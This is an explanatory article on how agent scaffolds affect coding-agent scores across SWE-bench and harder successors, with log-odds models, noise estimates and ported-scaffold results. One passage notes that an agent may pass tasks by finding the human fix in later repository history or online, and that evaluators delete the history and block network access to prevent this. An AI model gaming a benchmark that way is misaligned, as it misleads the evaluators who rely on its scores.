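# Do score differences between agent scaffolds persist on harder software-engineering benchmarks?

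## Scaffolds, benchmarks and the differences first seen on SWE-bench

A coding agent is a language model joined to software, called a scaffold (or often a harness), that lets it work on a code repository. The model only reads and writes text. The scaffold gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns their output and ends the session. Benchmarks for coding agents consist of programming tasks with automatic tests. They usually measure the resolve rate, the share of tasks in which the agent's final code passes tests that the agent could not see. The best-known benchmark is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in October 2023 and which now has subsets and successors.

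A resolve rate therefore describes a model and its scaffold together. On the early SWE-bench sets, the spread between a model's best and worst scores across scaffolds on the same tasks ranged from under ten percentage points to more than forty. Newer benchmarks have longer tasks, more programming languages and less familiar code. Whether the spreads persist on them matters to anyone who reads a leaderboard as a ranking of models or is choosing between building a better scaffold and waiting for a better model.

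### One task, from issue to score

Definitions of the scaffold differ mostly in how finely they divide it into parts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, name prompts, tools and control logic. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, count six parts: the observations the model receives, the context it carries, the control loop, the actions it can take, stored state, and verification. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues give a looser list that includes less obvious elements, such as calls to other models and voting among several attempts.

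A single session shows where these parts touch the score. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, the paper that introduced the scaffold of that name, show an agent editing a file of 3,093 lines in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. They also removed or replaced pieces of the scaffold one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model, on a set of 300 tasks. The complete scaffold resolved 18.0% of them, so each change has a rough price. (One task is a third of a point, and the smaller differences could be sampling noise.)

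The agent starts with the repository as it stood before a human developer fixed an issue, and with the text of that issue, usually a bug report (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The scaffold wraps the issue in a prompt, whose wording can affect whether the model passes. The research institute Epoch AI documents its own runs on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which describes a prompt that tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a method and then fail because the grader's tests still call the old name. SWE-agent's prompt also contains a worked demonstration, and removing it lowered the score by 1.7 points.

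Scaffolds also differ in their tools. The simplest offers only a command line, while SWE-agent adds commands for searching, viewing and editing. In the sympy file, the agent sees a window of numbered lines, with a count of the lines above and below it. It replaces lines 404 to 407 in one step to add a check that all the powers in an equation are the same. SWE-agent also rejects edits that introduce syntax errors. When Yang and colleagues removed the edit command, the resolve rate fell to 10.3%. But a badly designed tool can be worse than none. A search command that showed matches one by one lowered the rate to 12.0%, against 15.7% with no search command, because agents paged through every match and used up their budget. The model must also be able to use the tools. In their own runs on SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call them correctly and so failed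 the task, regardless of what they understood about the bug.

The scaffold then controls how much of each command's output goes back to the model. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at once. Showing whole files instead gave a score of 12.7%. If a search returns more than 50 results, SWE-agent withholds them and suggests a narrower query. Old output also piles up in the model's context, so SWE-agent shortens each observation before the last five to one line. Keeping the full history gave 15.0%.

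Scaffolds also differ in when they end a run. SWE-agent had a budget of $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed if it went over. Epoch AI allows two million uncached tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), reminds the model after each turn how many remain, and forces a submission at the limit. Some scaffolds generate several candidate patches and choose one, which raises both the score and the cost.

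The scaffold has no influence after the agent submits its patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests: those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved. An agent may pass by finding the human fix in the repository's later history or online, so Epoch AI deletes that history and cuts off network access. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests can also be too strict and reject correct code, since developers wrote them for one specific change.

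### The benchmarks

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks, chosen for self-contained bug fixes, and for a while most people used it to compare agents.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, also all in Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-validated subset. Ninety-three developers took part, and three of them checked each task for a clear issue text and fair tests. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain therefore rated the risk of contamination, the presence of tasks or solutions in a model's training data, as high.

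*DeNovoSWE* (2026), a paper on generating entire repositories from scratch, sorts SWE-bench's successors into multimodal, multi-language and long-horizon sets. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), in the first group, has 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript repositories for things like maps, diagrams and interface components. Every task has an image or video in its issue or its tests. Human annotators judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks that had one in the issue text. None of the repositories contains Python code, so the set tests how agents handle a change of language as well as visual information.

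Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multilingual apply the original format of issue, repository and hidden tests to programming languages other than Python. Their tasks don't require image understanding, so they isolate the effect of programming language better than SWE-bench Multimodal does.

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified and is designed to reduce contamination. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 come from companies' private code. The public code carries copyleft licences such as the GPL, which Scale AI expects to keep it out of training data. This assumes that model developers avoid code under such licences, so the private code is a firmer safeguard. The reference solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, while a typical Verified fix that takes under an hour changes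 about five to fourteen lines. The public tasks are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. At launch, with SWE-agent as the scaffold, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 resolved about 23% of the public tasks, while most top models were scoring above 70% on Verified.

Long-horizon benchmarks require many dependent steps. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks across 91 repositories and five languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix for a model to remember. It also wrote each grader by hand to check what the program does rather than how the code looks. According to Epoch AI, every current entry on the DeepSWE leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent, a small command-line scaffold, and agents have no internet access. This makes the comparison between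 models fair, but the leaderboard can't show how scores differ between scaffolds. Scores still have room to rise, since the highest DeepSWE result in a developer's own comparison of nine models, in *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), is about 75%. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with much longer sessions. Its 34 tasks take up to 20 hours each, and one is to rewrite the version-control program git in another language.

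### Spreads on Lite and Verified

The SWE-agent paper reports the early spread on Lite. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model throughout, a retrieval baseline scored 2.67%, an agent with only a command line scored 11.00%, and SWE-agent scored 18.00%, a spread of 15 points, or nearly sevenfold. But the retrieval baseline is hardly an agent, because a word-matching search picks files that resemble the issue text and the model writes a patch in one go, with no chance to run anything or look again. Letting the model act accounts for just over eight of the 15 points, and better tools and context handling account for the other seven.

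The order of the models changed too. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo in the retrieval setting (4.33% to 2.67%) but lower in SWE-agent (13.00% to 18.00%). The retrieval gap is five tasks, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself. It would be consistent with Yang and colleagues having developed the scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo.

By June 2025, Brand and Denain had gathered several pairs of SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model with different scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o rose from 23% in SWE-agent to 33.2% in Agentless, a fixed pipeline that first locates the faulty code and then repairs it. DeepSeek R1-0528 had the widest gap, scoring 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% with Agentless. However, DeepSeek reported the higher figure itself, and runs of the same model by two organisations differ in more than the scaffold.

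In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reported that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reads these figures as percentage points, which seems right. They are the largest gaps found, not typical ones, and Epoch AI does not name the scaffolds. Epoch AI thought weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold. It also warned that the company serving a model can change its score considerably, especially for open models, so the Kimi figure deserves more caution than the GPT-5 one. Two months later, Epoch AI rebuilt its own setup for Verified, and scores improved significantly. It had changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together, so the scaffold's contribution to the improvement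 is unknown.

Much larger gaps appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that runs many models through common evaluation software. Its page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random subset of 50 Verified tasks, lists two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 68% and 34%. The leaderboard names two scaffolds for this benchmark, SWE-agent and a "generalist", and the lower score is almost certainly the generalist's. Kapoor and colleagues built the generalist for several kinds of benchmark, not specifically for coding, and gave it one set of general-purpose tools and prompts. The model takes every action by writing Python code, including searching the web and fixing bugs. SWE-agent beat the generalist in 11 of the paper's 12 comparisons on these 50 tasks.

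Other models on the same page scored far worse in one scaffold than in the other. GPT-4.1 scored 44% in one and 2% in the other, o4-mini at its low reasoning setting 54% and 6%, and o3 46% and 0%. A basic incompatibility between model and scaffold is a more likely explanation for these gaps than an inability to program, since the same models fixed about half the bugs in one of the setups. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look weaker than it is. Claude Opus 4.1 had a smaller gap, with 61% and 42%. Most entries rest on a single run, and two runs of Opus 4.1 in the same setup scored 54% and 68%, so small differences on this page mean little, but o3's drop from 46% to 0% is much larger than the difference between those two runs.

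Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data across its benchmarks and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. They acknowledge that most of their comparisons use that one generalist scaffold as the baseline, and that a different baseline would have given different effects. The result is good evidence that a poorly fitting scaffold can severely lower a score, but much weaker evidence about how to choose between two competent coding scaffolds, as most developers must.

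### Verified in 2026

By September 2026, SWE-bench Verified had little room left to show score differences between scaffolds. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the results page of an independent evaluation company, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% in mini-SWE-agent, with a command line as its only tool, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models. At 97%, only 15 of the 500 tasks remain unsolved, so a better scaffold could add three points at most. Near the ceiling, a few points may reflect a large difference in ability, which is why log-odds are used, a scale that does not compress scores close to 0% or 100%. OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark in February. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

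The Vals AI table still has a few models in more than one scaffold. GPT 5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in Codex, which is OpenAI's own scaffold, and 76.2% in Factory, a commercial one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. These spreads of about six and three points are much smaller than the earlier ones. The order is also reversed. GPT-4 Turbo had scored seven points lower with a bare command line than with SWE-agent, but here the bare command line of mini-SWE-agent scored highest. The mini-SWE-agent runs were also more expensive, at $1.36 per task against $0.65 in Codex for GPT 5.5, and $1.92 against $0.67 in Claude Code for Opus 4.8, so some of the advantage may come from more work per task.

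The wide spreads came from older models, often paired with scaffolds that did not suit them, and from a set of short Python fixes that strong models have since nearly exhausted. Each of these could explain why the later gaps are small. If weak models needed the scaffolds' help, strong models should show small spreads on hard tasks too. If the scaffolds were a poor fit, large spreads should return whenever a scaffold is used with a model or a kind of code it does not suit, however good the model is. If SWE-bench Verified is merely running out of unsolved tasks, the spreads should widen again on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, where there is still room to improve.

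## How to compare spreads between easy and hard benchmarks

Spreads in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks because the same improvement in an agent changes its score by different amounts depending on the starting score. An agent that solves half its tasks has usually come close on many of the others, so a slightly better scaffold turns many failures into passes. The same improvement adds less at 97%, where few failures remain, or at 3%, where most failures are far from passing. A scaffold could therefore help a model equally on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified and still produce a wider spread on Pro. Scores also vary by chance, so part of any spread is unrelated to scaffolds.

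### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put models, scaffolds and tasks on one scale. They start from item response theory, a method for scoring exams such as the SAT, in which every test-taker has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. Their own step is to split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold:

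probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

Each language model has one ability value in every scaffold, each scaffold has one ability value with every model, and each task has one difficulty value for all agents. The sum x is the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), which the logistic function converts back into the probability p. When the combined ability of the model and scaffold equals the task's difficulty, x is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success. Nobody can observe these values directly, so Ge and colleagues estimate them all together from public records of which agents solved which tasks.

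Suppose an agent's log-odds of solving a task are 0.5 higher in one scaffold than in another. If the agent would solve the task 50% of the time in the weaker scaffold, it would solve it 62.2% of the time in the stronger one. A 90% chance would rise to 93.7%, and a 10% chance to 15.5%. The same difference in log-odds therefore adds 12.2 points in the middle of the range but only 3.7 or 5.5 points towards the ends. At 97%, Claude Opus 5's score on Verified, it would add 1.2 points.

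Spreads that differ widely in percentage points can look alike in log-odds. On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent scored 18% and a bare command line scored 11%, a gap of seven points, or 0.57 log-odds. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro, Kimi K3 scored 97.7% with its best scaffold and 96.0% with its worst. That gap is only 1.7 points, but it also comes to 0.57 log-odds because both scores are close to 100%.

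The formula applies to single tasks, but leaderboards publish averages. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving every task on one benchmark, while on another it has a 10% chance on half the tasks and a 90% chance on the rest. Its average score is 50% on both. The scaffold worth 0.5 log-odds raises the first score to 62.2% but the second to only 54.6%, and converting the second benchmark's averages into log-odds gives an effect of only 0.18. Log-odds of average scores therefore only approximate the scaffold's effect, and they understate it more when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks.

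With that caution, the estimates allow a rough forecast for the newer benchmarks. Ge and colleagues put the average difficulty at −0.87 for Verified tasks and 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro tasks, leaving out tasks that no agent solved. An agent with an 80% chance of solving the average Verified task has about a 53% chance of solving the average Pro task. For that agent, a scaffold advantage of 0.5 log-odds adds about 7 percentage points on the Verified task and 12 on the Pro task. The spread between scaffolds could therefore grow by three quarters from Verified to Pro even if the advantage in log-odds stayed the same.

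### How well models and scaffolds add up

The assumption that the two abilities add is convenient but could easily be wrong. Ge and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of difficult command-line tasks. They held back some pairings of model and scaffold and predicted their results from other agents that used the same model or the same scaffold. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

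| Prediction from | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average solve rate only | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| A fit that had seen all the results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum predicts almost as well as this kind of formula can. But the baseline in the first row ignores both the model and the scaffold, and much of the improvement over it must come from knowing the model, such as whether an agent runs on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-3.5. The test therefore shows that adding works well enough for prediction, but not how much the scaffold term contributes.

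It also doesn't rule out other ways of combining the two numbers. In a separate test on Verified, adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller gave 0.937. A version that let each model have its own sensitivity to scaffolds also scored 0.939. This last result matters most here because we need harder benchmarks partly to find out whether strong models are less sensitive to scaffolds than weak ones, and these data fit either answer.

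The individual scaffold estimates are less reliable than the overall fit. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, and a scaffold that appears once with a strong model tends to receive a high value, presumably because the data can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The estimates for scaffolds that appear often look sensible. The retrieval baseline is at −2.95 and SWE-agent at −0.71, a difference of 2.2 log-odds. This is close to the 2.1 implied by GPT-4 Turbo's scores on Lite, which are 2.67% with the retrieval baseline and 18% with SWE-agent.

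The formula can't measure scaffold effects on SWE-bench Pro or on GSO, a benchmark of making programs run faster, because within each dataset every model ran in the same scaffold. Raising the scaffold's ability by one and every task's difficulty by one would leave each prediction unchanged, so a useless scaffold on easy tasks would look the same as an excellent one on hard tasks. Fitting all four benchmarks together doesn't solve this, because it applies a scaffold value learned from the other two and so assumes that the scaffold's effect carries over to Pro and GSO.

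Some models also seem to work better with particular scaffolds. If model and scaffold abilities just added together, the stronger model should stay ahead in every scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. The comparisons used only 100 Verified tasks, so chance could have produced some of the reversals, but six of nine is a lot. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption that these abilities add may stop holding as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

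*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses a similar sum, with a term for each benchmark's difficulty, but fits it to raw scores. It finds that models differ 5.2 times as much as scaffolds do. Fitting raw scores this way assumes that a good scaffold adds as many points to a benchmark at 95% as to one at 50%, which can't be right near 100%. The ratio may still be a fair summary of the middle range.

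### How much of a spread is chance

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 points on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and 7 points on the 51 tasks that *SWE-Bench Pro V2* rates as hard. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 50% on those 51 tasks is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 64%.

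This figure depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark and partly on chance variation between runs, because a language model doesn't always produce the same text. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured only the variation between runs. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two settings of temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words), and repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 Verified tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then reached different solutions.

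Ten reruns of one agent are equivalent to ten equally good scaffolds, so these ranges show the spread that random variation alone can produce. This spread tends to be wider in studies that compare more scaffolds, because each extra one adds another chance of an unusually lucky or unlucky run. If each score has a random error of 1.5 points, which is typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' results, the expected gap between best and worst is 1.7 points for two equally good scaffolds, 2.5 for three, 3.5 for five and 4.6 for ten. On 51 tasks, the random error would be about three times as large, and three equally good scaffolds would differ by about eight points on average.

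The variation isn't always this large. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on Lite with GPT-4, and it scored between 17.33% and 18.67% each time. But the set of solved tasks changed between runs. The agent solved about 18% of the tasks in any one run and 32.67% in at least one of the six.

Comparing scaffolds on the same tasks removes the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. Suppose scaffold A solves 60 tasks that B fails, B solves 40 that A fails, and they agree on the remaining 631 of the 731. A leads by 20 tasks, or 2.7 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. On shared tasks, only the 100 disagreements help show which scaffold is better, and the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. McNemar's test gives the probability that 100 tosses of a fair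 coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40. That probability is about 6%, so the lead just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this task-by-task comparison whenever two models face the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to scaffolds. The comparison requires the result for each task, but many leaderboards publish only the totals.

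Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculated what differences paired tests can detect on Verified. On the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a human more than an hour, the typical rerun flipped 13% of outcomes between pass and fail, and so did the typical change of scaffold. At that rate, a paired test on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. On 445 easier tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Many published scaffold gains are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than 5, so a single run often can't confirm them.

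A statistically significant gap between scaffolds in a single run can also be misleading. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) as scaffolds. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and the gap was significant even after correcting for multiple comparisons. When both runs were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

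Repeated runs average out random variation in the agent's results but add no new tasks. A formula that treats three attempts at each of 51 tasks as 153 different tasks gives error bars that are too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

Converting scores to log-odds doesn't remove sampling noise, because it stretches the noise along with the effect. On 642 tasks, the size of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 0.08 log-odds, and a score near 97% has one of about 0.23. Kimi K3's spread of 0.57 log-odds on that benchmark may be as large an effect as SWE-agent's on Lite, or it may be mostly luck. Benchmarks with scores in the middle of the scale give much better evidence than converted scores from a benchmark where results are close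 to 100%.

### Three predictions for harder benchmarks

The simplest assumption is that a scaffold's advantage stays constant in log-odds. The spread between scaffolds in percentage points would then be widest where models score around 50% and would shrink as models improve beyond that. A wider spread on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified would be consistent with this assumption, as would a narrow spread on a benchmark where every model scores 5%.

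Another possibility is that the scaffold's effect grows with the length of the task. If a task fails whenever any one step goes wrong, a scaffold that cuts the risk per step from 2% to 1% raises the chance of success from 82% to 90% on a 10-step task (0.75 log-odds) and from 13% to 37% on a 100-step task (1.33 log-odds). Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it gives a reason to expect larger scaffold effects on longer tasks. A log-odds gap that widens as tasks get longer, for the same model and the same two scaffolds, would support this hypothesis.

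The effect may also shrink as models improve, if better models can do things that earlier ones needed a scaffold for. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds this pattern on the public Verified leaderboard. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold with many more tools than mini-SWE-agent, beat it by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the drop, because all four scores lie between 52% and 71%, and the advantage also falls in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25. SWE-agent's log-odds advantage over mini-SWE-agent falls from 0.39 to 0.18 between the same two models. These leaderboard entries cover only two models from one company, so they support the prediction but don't establish it. On open-ended repository tasks, the paper reports the opposite pattern, in which stronger models gain more from the richer scaffold.

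Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the same prediction in advance, but it failed. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve web searches and file reading rather than software engineering. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds and found that the scaffolds' effects differed between models. However, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, had the largest spread on the harder questions. Its spread was 28 points excluding attempts affected by a software fault, and 14 points including them. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

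Task length and model strength can have opposite effects on the spread between scaffolds, and comparing an old model on short tasks with a new model on long ones would mix the two effects. Separating them requires testing weak and strong models in the same scaffolds on the same hard tasks, with scores far enough from 0% and 100% for a difference to show.

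## Scaffolds built for Python, moved to other languages and visual tasks

Some of the first comparisons of scaffolds on harder tasks appeared in papers introducing new benchmarks. For baselines, these papers used the scaffolds that had done best on SWE-bench, which were written for Python and had to be adapted. An adapted scaffold may score badly because its way of solving problems is worse, or because some part that worked on Python code, such as a parser, no longer works. Both problems lower the resolve rate, so the scores alone can't show which is responsible.

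### JavaScript and images

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tried to run the four best open-source systems from the SWE-bench leaderboard on SWE-bench Multimodal, which has 619 visual JavaScript tasks. Language is not the only difference from SWE-bench Verified. Annotators expected 44% of the Multimodal tasks to take a developer over an hour, against 9% on Verified, and 28% of the reference solutions change more than one type of file. In 69 tasks, the grader compares screenshots pixel by pixel. The published scores cover 517 test tasks, and the other 102 were for development.

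Yang and colleagues did not score two of the four systems, AutoCodeRover and Moatless, because they decided that rebuilding either one for JavaScript would have produced a system with little resemblance to the original. AutoCodeRover gives the model search tools that depend on Python program analysis and on knowledge of particular SWE-bench repositories. Moatless builds a searchable index of the code with a parser that assumes Python's object-oriented structure.

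Agentless was also difficult to adapt. It uses Python's own parser to reduce a repository to an outline, from which the model chooses files to repair. It resolved 0% of the development tasks. Yang and colleagues then swapped in tree-sitter, a multi-language parsing library, but Agentless still resolved 0% because the step that locates the bug relied on Python-specific assumptions about the parser's output. They finally wrote a JavaScript parser from scratch, which took 15 hours, and rewrote the prompts. They called the result Agentless JS.

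SWE-agent took much less work to adapt, since it mostly gives the model a command line and an editor. The only change in the basic version was to pass images to the model. A second version, SWE-agent JS, replaced the check for Python syntax errors with one for JavaScript. SWE-agent M built on SWE-agent JS by adding a web browser, screenshots and an image viewer.

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
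|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent Base | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| SWE-agent JS | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent M | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| Agentless JS | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Retrieval baseline | 6.0% | 5.0% |

On SWE-bench Multimodal, the best score is 12.2%, and the spread between scaffolds is 9.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order of the scaffolds is also reversed from Python. GPT-4o scored 0.51 log-odds higher in Agentless than in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, but on Multimodal it scored 1.45 log-odds higher in the basic SWE-agent than in Agentless JS.

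A broken port explains this better than a bad method does. With GPT-4o, Agentless JS solved only about half as many tasks as the simple retrieval baseline. A pipeline that outscored SWE-agent in Python should do better than that baseline. Agentless JS was also bad at finding the right files, with an F1 score (which penalises both wrong and missed files) of 0.142 on the development tasks, against 0.367 for SWE-agent.

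One task shows what went wrong. The bug was in an interface component called Tab, written as an arrow function, a compact JavaScript notation. Agentless JS didn't recognise Tab as a component, so it hid the bug from the model and wrote a whole new Tab where the human developer had made a small change. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the raw code, it correctly identified Tab as the faulty part.

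Yang and colleagues conclude that scaffolds should offer good tools for interaction and leave the problem solving to the model. That may be right, but the Tab example only partly supports it, because a fixed pipeline that showed the model raw code could have avoided the same mistake.

The extra features in SWE-agent made no reliable difference. Five of its six scores are between 11.4% and 12.2%, each with a standard error of about 1.4 points. With the browser tools, agents spent about a fifth of their actions building web pages and taking screenshots, and almost three times as many runs hit the cost limit. Removing images lowered SWE-agent JS's score on the development tasks by three points, or about three tasks, with either model. That is too little to account for the gap between SWE-agent and Agentless JS, so the move to JavaScript seems to explain most of that gap.

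### Later scaffolds on the same visual tasks

Agentless JS's 6.2% is hard to blame on its fixed-pipeline design, because another fixed pipeline that can handle JavaScript scored about twice as high as SWE-agent on these tasks. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists that pipeline, a later relative of Agentless called Agentless-Lite, at 25.34% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent scored 12.19% with a model of the same name. The two entries may use different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact gap is uncertain.

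Developers also kept building pipelines for this benchmark. GUIRepair, from *Seeing is Fixing* (2025), replays the reported problem in a browser as part of a fixed workflow. *FailureMem* (2026) reran it as its main baseline, averaging three runs. *Seeing is Fixing* also lists other systems that used GPT-4o, including one called Computer-Use Agents, which resolved 20.12%. Agentless JS resolved 3.1% with the same model, so the spread for GPT-4o is 17 points, nearly twice the original one. The early ceiling of about 12% was therefore partly due to the scaffolds available to Yang and colleagues.

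Soni and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both OpenHands and OpenHands-Versa, their extension of it. OpenHands could already browse web pages as text. Versa adds screenshots, web search, a viewer for other file formats and a prompt every ten steps for the model to review its plan. OpenHands scored 31.72% and Versa 31.33%, a difference of two tasks out of 517. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the same additions raised the score from 37.21% to 51.16%.

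Visual browsing brought no gain, which is a little surprising on a benchmark chosen for its visual content. Versa did use the browser to check its changes to web pages, but Soni and colleagues found that it often failed for more ordinary reasons, such as writing too few tests, not running the repository's existing tests, or stopping too early. OpenHands already supported several programming languages, so neither scaffold in this pair had to recover from a broken Python tool. Without that problem, their scores differ very little, though similar scores would be expected from two scaffolds that share most of their design.

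### Seven more languages

Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-SWE-bench*, adapted three scaffolds to a benchmark of 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. They ran nine models in each scaffold and included the 500 Verified tasks for Python. Writing new prompts was the easiest change, and the other changes differed a lot between scaffolds.

Agentless, adapted as MagentLess, changed the most. MagentLess shows the model whole files instead of outlines, which are hard to produce in some languages. It uses tree-sitter to extract functions and classes, and it drops files with irrelevant extensions so that large repositories fit in the model's context. Zan and colleagues also removed the last stage of Agentless, which tests several candidate patches and picks one. That stage is not specific to any language, but running the tests across many languages was too cumbersome.

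Zan and colleagues adapted SWE-agent for languages other than Python and called the result MSWE-agent. It cuts off overly long command output and avoids commands that crashed or never finished in some languages. It also keeps compiled files out of the patch, because in C and C++ these files could stop the grader from applying the patch. For Python, Zan and colleagues kept the original SWE-agent and did not cut off long output.

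MopenHands is an adaptation of OpenHands that also excludes compiled files. Its most telling change is a bug fix. OpenHands displayed tabs as spaces when it printed the agent's changes, and a patch with the wrong whitespace can't be applied, which was a particular problem in Go. A correct repair could therefore fail because of how the scaffold printed it. Other researchers have since varied the patch format on its own.

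The table gives scores for six of the models, in the order Agentless, SWE-agent, OpenHands (or their adapted versions). Scores for the seven other languages are averaged, weighted by number of tasks. Spreads are in percentage points, with log-odds in brackets.

| Model | Python scores (%) | Python spread | Other languages, scores (%) | Other languages, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6 / 45.8 / 52.2 | 7.6 (0.30) | 4.8 / 8.4 / 9.3 | 4.5 (0.71) |
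| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4 / 24.8 / 39.0 | 17.6 (0.80) | 4.8 / 7.0 / 8.0 | 3.2 (0.54) |
| OpenAI o1 | 48.2 / 28.8 / 16.0 | 32.2 (1.59) | 6.3 / 5.6 / 3.1 | 3.2 (0.76) |
| GPT-4o | 36.2 / 18.8 / 25.6 | 17.4 (0.90) | 3.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 1.3 (0.45) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 / 4.2 / 27.8 | 36.8 (2.76) | 4.7 / 4.7 / 2.9 | 1.8 (0.51) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2 / 2.0 / 26.0 | 40.2 (3.58) | 5.9 / 3.2 / 2.5 | 3.4 (0.89) |

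In percentage points, the spread in scores between the three hurriedly ported scaffolds was narrower outside Python for all nine models, which is unsurprising because nearly every score is below 10%. But the spread also narrowed in log-odds for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which it widened, although hurried porting might be expected to widen it generally.

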